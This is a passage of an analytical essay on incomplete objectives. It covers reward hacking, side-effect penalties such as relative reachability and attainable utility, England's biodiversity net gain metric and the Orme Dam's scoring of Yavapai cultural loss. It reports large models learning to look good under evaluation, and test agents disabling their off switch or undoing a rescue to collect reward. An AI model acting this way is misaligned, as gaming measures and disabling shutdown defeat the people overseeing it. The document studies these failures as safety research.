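A safety specification differs from this objective because it usually sets a threshold. If the rule is that a must be at least 7, a controller can satisfy it at 7 and leave 3 units for b, which does the person little harm. But the rule also permits an a of 9.99, which leaves almost nothing for b. The 3 units are safe only if nothing else rewards the controller for increasing a. Suppose a is the water that a dam sends through its turbines and b is the water it leaves in the river. The owner sells electricity, so a controller that maximizes profit within the rules will keep diverting water from the river to the turbines.

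According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising an imperfect objective stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the measure, and can become actively harmful when the reverse is true. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that large models, rather than collapsing, more often learn to look good under evaluation without giving developers what they want.

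### Naming everything and weighing it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that naming every attribute people value may not be enough. It studies objectives that reward more of every such attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Suppose the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. Then some objective of this kind will drive the world's value to a given level η or below if, and only if, people value at η or less at least one combination where no attribute can rise without another falling.

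In the ten-unit example, the objective 999 ln a + ln b includes both attributes, but gives b so little weight that the best split is 9.99 to 0.01, which leaves the person with a utility of −2.3. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

Their other theorems concern tests of whether an AI system's values match people's. Two railway switches can be set in four ways, one of which makes two trains crash. A system could agree with people about the other three settings and still rate the crash highest. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, only a test that requires complete agreement rules out every such system. In a continuous world, even a test that allows only a tiny rate of disagreement can pass a system that places high value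 on the worst state and a narrow region around it.

Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is an unnatural shape, and that they prove only that catastrophic objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one. I find the result about trade-offs more worrying than the spike, because badly chosen weights are common. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one.

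### Penalising lost options

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another remedy, making the robot hold every omitted attribute constant so that any gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. Suppose a starts at 2 and b, the omitted attribute, at 3, with 5 units unused. The robot can raise a to 7 without changing b, and the person's utility rises from 1.8 to 3.04. But the designers would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. They also show that people can help by changing the objective as the robot works, though someone then has to notice that b is falling.

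Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to protect unknown attributes with a general penalty. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s has moved from a baseline state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette.

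The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal:

- *The starting state.* In a small grid game, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating it is irreversible, so some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt.
- *Inaction since the start.* In another game, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. Some agents therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.
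- *Stepwise inaction.* The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This removed both incentives, although the agent has to simulate the following steps to catch delayed effects.

For the distance d, Krakovna and colleagues used lost options. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. In the simplest version, R is the probability of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all the states in the model:

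d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S.

Suppose a room has five positions and two vases, each intact or broken, which makes 20 states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all 20. Breaking one vase leaves 10 within reach, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves 5, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder measure that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first vase, so the agent has no reason to spare the second. In a game where the agent had to move a box out of its way, agents with the cruder measure pushed the box into a corner from which they could never retrieve it. Agents with relative reachability took a longer path and pushed the box somewhere they could retrieve it from.

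Relative reachability combined with stepwise inaction did well in all three games. But it compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids, and it weights every state equally.

### Random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it does not pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect from the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

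P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ · P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where λ sets the agent's caution. Suppose there are two extra goals, and the agent could still earn 10 points on each after doing nothing. An action that breaks a machine lowers that to 4 on one goal. The penalty P is 6 and the scale Σ Qᵢ is 20, so with λ at 0.67, the value in most of the paper's tests, the agent loses about 0.2 points.

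The extra goals can be random. One side effect can hamper many goals, as spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. In one game, five random reward functions were enough.

The penalty also counts gains, because otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without being penalized. An agent that nobody can switch off can collect more of almost any reward, so disabling the switch raises nearly every Qᵢ.

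The researchers tested these choices in five small games. An agent fails if it traps a crate in a corner, bumps into a person, disables its off switch, puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt or stops a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
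| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every game if it used their baseline and also counted gains. All the agents with penalties in this table planned ahead with perfect models of their games, and a version without such a model still disabled the off switch. With λ above 1, the agent was too cautious to complete any task that ended the game, because nothing is attainable after the end.

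### Green cells in SafeLife

These games had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which described avoiding side effects as a large and unsolved problem, provided a harder test with billions of states. The test is a game based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent builds or removes patterns, and a careless move can set off changes that spread across the grid.

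Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) could not reuse the earlier random goals at this scale, because an agent would have needed far too much trial and error to learn how much reward it could still get from each one. Instead, they let an agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress the game's images into a single number, and used that number as the only extra reward. They compared their agent with an ordinary one and with a crude alternative that lost points for every cell that differed from its starting value.

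| Task | Side effects, compared with the ordinary agent | Task reward, compared with the ordinary agent | Crude penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

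These are impressive results for a penalty based on one number that nobody chose for its meaning. The crude penalty did better than the new method on side effects where nothing moved by itself, but it failed where the world kept changing. The new method was also hard to tune. Four or eight extra rewards worked worse than one, and the researchers did not understand why. A strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

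The agent received no list of harms, but the researchers scored its side effects only on green cells, comparing those present at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. An agent that destroyed every yellow pattern and left the green ones alone would have had a perfect side-effect score. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that works in many settings. Without such a measure, researchers evaluate a general penalty against a specific list of harms.

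### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026) later adapted the idea to language models in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace attainable rewards with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They raise the penalty's weight, λ, after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target and removes the guesswork in choosing λ, but the adjustment responds only to outcomes that somebody has defined as bad and can observe.

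In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that can harm an absent team. Penalising the harmful favours cut the harm rate in cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that reported downstream errors helped agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so. Both methods depend on the designers knowing that the absent team exists, so they are closer to an ordinary rule than to a penalty for harms nobody listed.

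The older work used the do-nothing baseline to restrain the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares the baseline with a reference value for judging how well an agent performs.

### Which omissions a penalty can repair

A general penalty can make up for a missing harm category. For example, the model used by the hospital robot that must give a patient her diagnosis might have two yes-or-no variables, whether the patient knows and whether the ward knows. No listed harm covers the ward finding out. All four states are reachable at the start. Because people can't forget a diagnosis on request, telling the patient quietly leaves two states reachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. Reading the diagnosis aloud leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. If both ways of telling her earn the same reward, the robot will tell her quietly.

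The example also shows that the penalty does not distinguish intended effects from harmful ones. It is 0.5 for informing the patient, which is the robot's job, and only 0.25 more for informing everyone else. The robot will read aloud if that saves enough time to outweigh the extra 0.25.

Relative reachability and attainable utility can't make up for a variable missing from the model. Both are calculated from states, so they give the same penalty to any two situations that the model merges. If the robot's model has no variable for what people on the ward know, reading aloud and whispering get the same penalty. In the four-state dam model, a high release gets the same penalty with or without a ceremony on the bank, whatever the values of β and λ.

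Even with the right variables, lost options are a poor measure of some harms. For example, a model might include a variable for the ceremony, and a high release might drive people off the bank. When the water goes down and people come back another day, every state in the model is within reach again, so the simplest form of relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. A variable recording whether this year's ceremony was completed would make the loss permanent in the model, but a modeller would add it only after understanding that a ruined ceremony differs from a postponed one.

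Stepwise inaction has a similar weakness, because doing nothing is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if it does nothing, so a comparison with doing nothing would not penalise the car for spilling coffee. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine is a worse case. Staying put is the baseline, so the robotaxi receives no penalty for delaying the fire engine and may receive one for moving out of the way.

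Engineers could cover what the model leaves out by calculating the penalty from raw observations, as Turner and colleagues did with SafeLife's images. A camera over the riverbank would record the people at the ceremony whether or not anyone had thought of them. It would also record shadows, drifting branches and a man packing up his fishing rod, and a penalty on every changed pixel would penalize the dam for all of these. In SafeLife, the crude penalty had a similar fault, and where cells kept changing by themselves it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. Compressing the image removes some of this noise, but it could also remove the ceremony. The SafeLife agent also had a clear view of the grid around it, and its designers had not yet tested the method where important things are out of sight.

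Camera images cannot show which changes matter, or to whom. People care about some states far more than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights and learning those weights from human feedback.

### Puddles, gulls and sleeping customers

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, start from people's complaints and collect cases in which a system did its task well given the information it had. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and soak a pedestrian. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. That problem appeared only after the product reached customers in Asia who lay on the floor, which suggests that its designers had pictured homes where people don't.

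A system can observe an effect without recognising it as harmful. For example, a robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have no reason to avoid making another. It lacks a harm category that covers scratches, which a person can supply by objecting.

In the method Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects and learns a penalty for them from people's feedback on its actions. It then looks for a plan that reduces the penalty without hurting its main task by more than a fixed amount, called the slack. Suppose the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes. The car will take a 21-minute route around the puddles but not a 25-minute one. The task still ranks above the side effect, but the slack lets the side effect change some decisions. The researchers say this ranking makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical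 harms.

Feedback can reveal that a model is missing something without adding it to the model. Suppose a street has a puddle one day in ten, each splash brings a complaint and a penalty of 10, and the car's model contains streets and speeds but no puddles. The car learns that driving fast down this street brings an average penalty of 1. If it values the time saved at 2, it keeps driving fast and splashing people, and if it values the time at 0.5, it drives slowly even on dry days. To fix this, someone has to read the complaints, see that they all came after rain, and add a variable for puddles.

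Complaints led to this kind of repair in Boston, where self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles kept stopping for gulls that would not leave the road. Engineers later programmed in the fact that the cars could edge forward and startle the birds. The repair treated the delay as the harm and startling the gulls as acceptable. Most passengers would probably agree, but their feedback could not have shown how the repair affected the gulls.

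Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback is expensive and may be late or biased, and that people and agents may describe the same situation in different terms. They propose asking users how much harm to tolerate. In the puddle case, the user is inside the car and stays dry. Pedestrians who get splashed have a say only if the company gives people outside its cars a way to complain and counts their reports.

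## England's biodiversity metric and ecological harm

Beetles cannot complain when they are harmed, so people have to decide beforehand how a system will count harm to them. Dalrymple and colleagues leave that decision open in their climate example, in which an AI agent designs geoengineering schemes. The specification requires a stable climate and "the health of the ecosystem", but the world model they sketch covers only climate dynamics. Unless modellers add variables for living things, the verifier can judge an ecosystem only by its climate.

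*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, also names ecological and biodiversity modelling as a possible application. She suggests that verifiers in such fields may have to check models for consistency rather than correctness.

English planning law turns a phrase like "the health of the ecosystem" into a formula. Since 2024, most new developments have had to produce a "biodiversity net gain" of at least 10%, which developers demonstrate with an official calculation. The calculation has a fixed list of variables, though it isn't a formal proof, and a planning officer can check whether a project meets the 10% threshold.

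### How a field becomes 16 units

The calculation measures habitats, not animals or plants. Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), which the environment department last updated in June 2026, tells ecologists to divide a site into parcels of habitat and score each one:

biodiversity units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance.

| Factor | Scores | What it reflects |
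|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | How rare, species-rich and protected this type of habitat is |
| Condition | Usually 1 to 3, in half steps | How close the parcel is to the best state for its type |
| Strategic significance | 1, 1.1 or 1.15 | Whether local plans treat the place as important for nature |

Suppose a developer wants to build on 2 hectares of grassland. The habitat type has medium distinctiveness (4), the grassland is in moderate condition (2) and no local plan mentions it (1). It is worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 biodiversity units, so the developer has to finish with at least 17.6, which is 10% more.

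New habitat counts for fewer units than the formula alone would give, because it may fail and takes years to mature. Suppose the developer buys an arable field worth 2 units a hectare and turns it into the same kind of grassland, worth 8. If the discounts for difficulty and delay multiply to 0.7, the new grassland counts as 5.6 units a hectare, a gain of 3.6. Replacing the whole site's units would then take about 4.9 hectares. Units are also discounted for distance. They count in full if the new habitat is in the same planning authority or natural region as the development, at three-quarters if it is in a neighbouring one, and at half if it is farther away, which would double the land needed to 9.8 hectares.

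Defra restricts trading between habitats because a single unit would let developers trade any habitat for any other. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate units, which developers cannot exchange for the units used for fields and woods. A developer who destroys medium-distinctiveness grassland must replace it with other grassland in the same band or with a habitat from a higher band. But these rules apply only up to no net loss. In the example, they cover the first 16 units, and the remaining 1.6 can come from any habitat measured by area.

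Condition and area remain interchangeable within a habitat type. Two hectares of high-distinctiveness woodland in poor condition score 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 units (area × distinctiveness × condition). If a developer builds on one hectare and improves the other to moderate condition, the remaining hectare also scores 1 × 6 × 2 = 12 units before discounts, even though half the woodland is gone. Defra warns of this effect and asks developers to consider planting trees as well, but the formula doesn't require it.

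The government chose not to assign a value to ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats. Ecologists record them, but the calculation leaves them out of the baseline, and the developer must agree separate compensation for any damage. This prevents developers from offsetting the loss of an ancient wood with enough new grassland. However, a project could destroy part of an ancient wood and still show a 10% gain on everything else, so a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the project spared the wood.

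### Comparing units with plants, birds and insects

Distinctiveness reflects the species that a type of habitat generally supports, so species enter the formula as an average for that type. Two fields of the same size, type, condition and location get the same score even if only one has a colony of rare butterflies.

How much this matters depends on how well the average predicts what lives in a particular place. In *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) tested the metric at 24 English sites where ecologists had recorded wildlife for years. They calculated units per hectare, which ranged from 2 to 24, and compared them with measures such as the number of species, the number of threatened species and how widespread those species were.

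| Group | Sites with data | How ecologists recorded it | Relationship with units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 23 | About 50 plots per site, mostly 2 metres square | Correlated with most measures |
| Birds | 8 | Two walks per site, each about 1 km | None found |
| Butterflies | 13 | Repeated walks along a fixed route of about 1–2 km | None found |

The relationship was weak even for plants, with each extra unit associated with 1% more species. In the grassland example, a 10% gain raises the score from 8 units a hectare to 8.8, which corresponds to 0.8% more plant species, or 0.2 species on a plot with 25.

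The results for birds and butterflies are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. A study of only eight sites can easily miss a moderate relationship. The scores were also less precise for these groups, because Marshall and colleagues had to average them over the land around each walking route. And the study compares different places at roughly one time, so it doesn't track what happens when a site's score rises, as the policy intends.

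Other studies had similar results, though. In *A globally influential area‐condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025) compared scores with invertebrates on arable land and grassland, and found that sites of the same type had very different communities. Carbon Pulse's *BNG metric fails to capture invertebrate biodiversity, study says*, which covers an earlier version of the work, reports that the researchers surveyed in August and September 2022, then returned in 2023 to survey a wider range of habitats with better traps. They again found no significant relationship between scores and the number of ground invertebrates. A preliminary study by Hawkins and colleagues, cited by Marshall and colleagues, tested an earlier version of the metric in southern England and found no consistent link between scores and the number of conservation-priority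 species.

The finding about sites of the same type is the most damaging. Defra could correct scores that put habitats in the wrong order, but it would need a new variable, such as an insect count, to distinguish two fields of the same type and condition, and someone would have to collect that data.

### Ragwort, swifts and felled woods

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe an ideal classification system as one that sorts by consistent principles, has categories that don't overlap and covers everything. They argue that no working system meets all these conditions. People who run real systems put cases that fit badly into residual categories such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified", and later readers of the records can no longer tell those cases apart.

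One of Bowker and Star's examples is a catalogue of nursing work. Hospital records had no entry for much of what nurses do, so administrators could easily overlook it when they allocated money. Nurses and researchers in Iowa drew up a standard list of tasks to make the work visible. Bowker and Star sympathised with the project but saw its drawbacks, because hospitals could also use the list to monitor nurses, and some of the work is hard to describe as a task.

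Insects are in a similar position to the nurses before the catalogue. Marshall and colleagues note that an insect may need several habitats during its life, or depend on a feature that assessors overlook or even treat as a defect. At Knepp, a rewilded estate in West Sussex, people who tried out the scoring found that ragwort and bramble scrub lowered the grassland's condition score, according to the University of Oxford's *Net biodiversity gain*. Farmers have good reason to dislike ragwort, which is poisonous to livestock. But cinnabar moth caterpillars eat it, so the assessor sees a plant the moth needs and counts it as a defect. Clearing the ragwort to improve the score would remove the caterpillars' food.

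The metric's formula counts a building as a sealed surface, which is worth no units, and has no category for birds that nest in it. A developer who demolishes an old warehouse therefore loses no units, whether or not swifts nest under its roof.

A residual category can also protect nature if its default value is high. If someone has felled a wood and left no evidence of its type or condition, Defra requires compensation as if it had been high-distinctiveness woodland. This reduces the incentive to fell a wood before surveying it. The rule will sometimes require too much compensation for a poor plantation, whereas the zero score for buildings means developers owe none for the swifts that nest in them.

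### What the metric's defenders can reply

Defra's guide calls units "a proxy for biodiversity", says that the metric is not a comprehensive ecological model, and tells users to combine it with expert advice and local evidence. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the metric for not measuring all of nature.

However, a disclaimer influences a project less than a legal threshold does. The developer in the example needs 17.6 units and has a commercial reason to find the cheapest ones. As in the earlier models of incomplete objectives, this search can deplete whatever the score omits, and an AI system that planned developments could find cheap units faster than a consultant could.

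Relying more on judgement also has problems. Marshall and colleagues explain that governments have made such metrics more prescriptive partly because outcomes were poor when the metrics were only advisory, and because local regulators lacked the capacity to evaluate projects. A mandatory formula, even a crude one, may well protect more habitat than a subtle report that a busy planning officer can ignore.

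The second reply is that other laws protect species. Defra says that the metric does not override existing protections, licences or planning policy. This helps the swifts only partly. It is an offence to deliberately destroy a wild bird's nest while the bird is using it, so the demolition has to wait, but the law on nests no longer stops it once the swifts have left for Africa. Most insects have no legal protection of their own, so the habitat score is often their main safeguard. An engineer who turned English planning rules into a specification would have to encode the species laws as well as the metric, and those laws refer to things the metric has no variables for.

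Lastly, defenders can point out that a published formula can be corrected. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument for explicit safety specifications, which outsiders can audit and dispute. The validation studies support this argument, because researchers could calculate the scores and compare them with real wildlife, which they could not have done with a planning officer's private impression of a field. Marshall's paper recommends changes to the distinctiveness scores, the condition scores and the trading rules, and one of its co-authors, Jo Treweek, helped design the framework from which every version of the metric descends.

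### What successive versions added and dropped

The record of revisions is less encouraging for species. In 2018 Natural England, the government's nature adviser, promised that an updated metric would treat ecological connectivity better, according to *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain*. The resulting version 2.0 multiplied each habitat's score by a factor for its connections to other habitats. The current formula has no such factor, perhaps partly because connectivity is hard to measure. *Evaluating natural capital performance of urban development through system dynamics*, a London case study that used version 2.0, had no suitable field data on connectivity and relied on expert opinion.

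Most of the revisions since 2024 are clarifications. The guide's history lists new definitions of private gardens and canals, and more advice on trees and riverbanks. The *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides version history* includes corrected difficulty scores for some ponds, sand pits and sealed surfaces. Such errors are easy to find because the calculation is explicit. None of the listed changes to the guide adds a variable for species.

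Once a local nature recovery strategy is published, the metric's strategic significance score no longer reflects the location of the habitat a developer destroys. Before publication, an ecologist can give a field a score of 1.15 if the planning authority's documents identify its habitat as important. The 2-hectare grassland would then be worth 18.4 units, and the developer would need 20.24. After publication, the ecologist must score existing habitat at 1, so the same field is worth 16 units and the developer needs 17.6. New habitat can still earn 1.15 if it delivers what the strategy proposes for that place, which gives developers a reason to create habitat where it will help most.

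Defra also lets planners depart from the standard method in "exceptional ecological circumstances". These cover projects such as restoring a river's bends or creating heathland, where the formula may understate the benefit. An ecologist cannot use the exception to raise a field's score for unusual wildlife it already has.

Another change would relax the discount for distance. *Biodiversity net gain*, a briefing by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the government plans to base the discount on nature recovery areas. England has 48 of these areas and 337 local planning authorities, so a recovery area is on average about seven times the size of a planning authority, and developers would have a much wider choice of land that counts in full. That should make compensation cheaper and could support larger nature reserves. It could also move the gain farther from the people and animals that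 lose the original habitat.

### Losses too small to count

The metric does not register a colony of rare butterflies because none of its variables distinguishes the colony's field from the one next door. Other ecological harms affect things the metric does measure, such as hectares of grassland, but are spread across many projects in amounts too small to show up in any one of them.

Suppose a butterfly colony needs 20 hectares of grassland within flying distance and has 24. Twenty developers each build on 0.2 hectares, which leaves exactly 20, and the colony survives. A twenty-first developer builds on another 0.2 hectares, and the colony dies out. An assessor who looked only at each site would have found nothing unusual about the last one. Each developer could also have shown a 10% gain by paying for new grassland in another county.

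To solve this, the assessors need a variable for the total grassland left in the area. Adding a butterfly count to every site assessment would not be enough, since the colony might never visit most of the plots. A running total would not help the swifts in the warehouse, because every entry would be zero.

Developers also need not record a habitat as lost if they can restore its type and condition within two years. In June 2026 the guide extended this limit to five years for low-value habitats on nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as major roads and power stations. Even if grass recovers completely in that time, insects that live for one year and have nowhere else to go will not.

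In December 2025 the government announced that it would exempt the smallest sites from the biodiversity net gain requirement. Defra's April post *Biodiversity net gain* (2026) describes this and other changes made after a consultation as a way to reduce administrative burdens on smaller developers. The new rules took effect on 6 August 2026. According to Defra's July post *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), they exempt sites of up to 0.2 hectares, and temporary developments if the land is restored within five years. Neither exemption applies if the project harms an officially listed priority habitat on the site. But the government also removed an older exemption for people building their own homes.

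The 0.2-hectare grassland in the example is worth only 1.6 units, but a thousand such sites cover 200 hectares and hold 1,600 units. Their developers no longer have to provide the 1,760 units that the old rule would have required. Burges Salmon (2026), another law firm, reports that the exemption should cover more than half of the smallest applications that had been delivering net gain.

Defra argues that the exemption frees resources for larger developments, which have the greatest impact. It also argues that planners should still refuse permission where a project would cause significant harm that nobody can avoid, reduce or compensate for. The first point is plausible, since an ecologist's survey costs a small builder proportionately more. The second doesn't help with losses of this kind, because a planner who judges each application separately will never consider the loss of 1.6 units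 of ordinary grassland significant.

CIEEM's *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026) reports that the Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's independent reviewer, rated the impact assessment for the exemption "not fit for purpose", its lowest rating. Among other faults, the committee found that the assessment did not evaluate how the earlier policy on small sites had worked. CIEEM is the professional body for ecologists, and its members earn fees from these surveys, but the rating came from the committee. CIEEM also objects to an older exemption that lets developers decide for themselves, with no independent check, that a project's impact is negligible.

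In August the government was still considering a further exemption for some housing on brownfield (previously developed) land. Research part-funded by CIEEM found that exempting small brownfield sites would harm disadvantaged communities most, and they already have the least access to nature. Biodiversity units could not show that pattern even if every site were included, because they don't record who lives nearby.

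A limit on the total loss in each county would be easy to write and would allow small projects to go ahead until their combined losses reached it, but someone would have to track those losses. Exempt developers do not have to calculate biodiversity units, and the committee rated the government's plan for monitoring the policy as weak. To find out how much grassland had been lost on its exempt sites, a council would have to survey them itself before construction began.

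## The Orme Dam and cultural loss

England's biodiversity metric leaves out insects mainly because nobody counts them. In Arizona in the late 1970s, government analysts put a number on a cultural loss, and the people who would have suffered it objected to the number.

The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams in the American West, wanted to build Orme Dam near Phoenix, where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. The dam was part of the Central Arizona Project, a plan to bring Colorado River water to the middle of the state. Its reservoir would have covered most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to a community of Yavapai, a Native American people. According to *Water-rights Settlements and Reclamation in Central Arizona as a Cross-cultural Experience* (Matsui, 2011), the dam would have taken 16,952 acres and displaced about 279 of the tribe's 330 members. Matsui describes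 the land as almost 85% of the reservation, but the same article gives the reservation's total area as 25,000 acres, which would make it 68%.

In return, the government would pay the market price for the land and set aside 2,500 acres of national forest for resettlement. Under *43 USC 1522*, the tribe would also have the right to run recreational facilities on its part of the new lake's shore. If the tribe refused, the Secretary of the Interior could take the land through the courts.

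### Thirty years of plans without the Yavapai

The sociologist Wendy Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam and did fieldwork on the reservation. In *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994), she reports that for the first thirty years of planning, the Bureau never formally acknowledged that the Yavapai were relevant to the decision. The Bureau's documents did not mention them, so the dam's effect on them was a missing variable.

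The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies, including the Bureau, to publish a statement of effects before taking any action that might significantly affect the environment. The statement must compare several alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bureau's first statement on the Central Arizona Project, in 1972, left out the Yavapai. A 1976 statement was the first to analyse how the dam would affect them.

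That analysis relied on the Yavapai's history. In February 1875, the government marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains to another reservation, and many died on the way. In 1903, Theodore Roosevelt created the Fort McDowell reservation on a small part of their old homeland, and the Yavapai understood his order as a promise that nobody would force them off it again. The consultants who wrote the 1976 analysis reasoned that a people who had survived earlier removals would probably survive this one. The Natelson Company, a consulting firm working for the Bureau, promised the tribe "a virtually boundless opportunity for economic benefit".

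The first time the Bureau included cultural loss, it treated past suffering as evidence of resilience and set the expected loss close to zero. Readers of the earlier documents could at least have noticed that nobody had considered the Yavapai, but this document might have led them to conclude that experts had looked and found little harm.

The Yavapai did not accept it. The analysis helped them and their supporters organise, and in September 1976 the tribe voted against the dam by 144 to 57. The Bureau later withdrew the statement.

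### How the analysts scored the plans

In 1978 the Bureau began again with the Central Arizona Water Control Study, the largest and most expensive study it had ever done. The people in charge were planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts, whom the Bureau had hired because of the new law. They worked in an organisation that engineers had run since 1902.

Federal rules for water projects already required something broader than a comparison of costs and benefits. Planners had to report effects under four headings, which Creighton, Delli Priscoli and Dunning (1998), in *Public Involvement Techniques*, list as national economic development, environmental quality, regional economic development and social well-being. The analysts produced numbers in several ways:

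| Part of the study | What it covered | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic analysis | Costs and benefits of each plan, including the land | Dollars |
| Public values assessment | What members of the public wanted from a plan | A preference score, based on trade-offs between attributes |
| Social analysis | Effects such as moving the Yavapai, moving some other residents and reducing floods | Weighted ratings, combined into a "Social Well-Being Account" |

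In a trade-off scheme of this kind, analysts rate each plan on each attribute. They then ask people how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another, turn the answers into weights, and add up each plan's weighted ratings.

Espeland gives no numerical weights, but reports that the social analysts gave a large weight to the land's importance to the Yavapai and justified it with the history of forced removals. That history appeared briefly in a report that few people saw, and not at all in the environmental impact statement. The summary of the social analysis compared "Indian relocations" with "non-Indian relocations" and listed a weight for each.

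Commensuration of this kind assumes that people can state what something is worth only by comparing it with something else, and that putting it on a common scale does not change its meaning in a way that harms the decision. Later critics have identified the same process. Goodale (2023), in *Justice in the Vernacular*, discusses the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's finding that human rights indicators depend on commensuration that mostly goes unseen. Cooper, in *Waters Resist*, a paper on the Orme Dam, argues that modern planning reduces water to a chemical formula and ignores its social and political setting.

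### Porter on distrusted officials

No law required the analysts to put everything on a common scale. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work Espeland draws on, has an explanation for why they did. He argues that officials turn to numbers when people suspect them of bias or corruption and want a say in their decisions. These officials cannot simply give their judgement, as trusted officials can, so they need a procedure that seems to leave no room for it. Porter thinks numbers get at least as much of their authority from being impersonal as from any claim that they are true.

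This fits the Bureau well. One planner told Espeland that after the public relations disaster of 1976, the Bureau needed "an objective, scientific analysis". The new staff also had to establish their authority among hostile engineers, and they expected courts to examine their work.

Porter's argument explains why officials use numbers but doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. A distrusted agency may have good reason to give up some discretion, and the Yavapai had more cause than most to distrust officials. According to Matsui, when the tribe rejected the dam at a public meeting in 1969, Bureau of Indian Affairs staff reported that members supported the dam, which would have been harder to do if there had been a written count.

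But a published method helps only the people who can follow it. The Bureau's calculation had so many steps that it was hard to trace the result back to anyone's values, and some Yavapai thought the complexity distracted people from a simple question. "White men like to count things that aren't there," one elder told Espeland. This is a problem for the claim that explicit models are easy to correct, because the people who know most about a harm may not be able to find where the model is wrong.

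### Refusing to name a price

For most Yavapai, expressing the land's value as a number changed what the land meant. One teenager said, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." The reservoir would have covered a cemetery where their dead were buried, and they believed that being Yavapai meant having a relationship with this particular land, so neither money nor other land could replace it.

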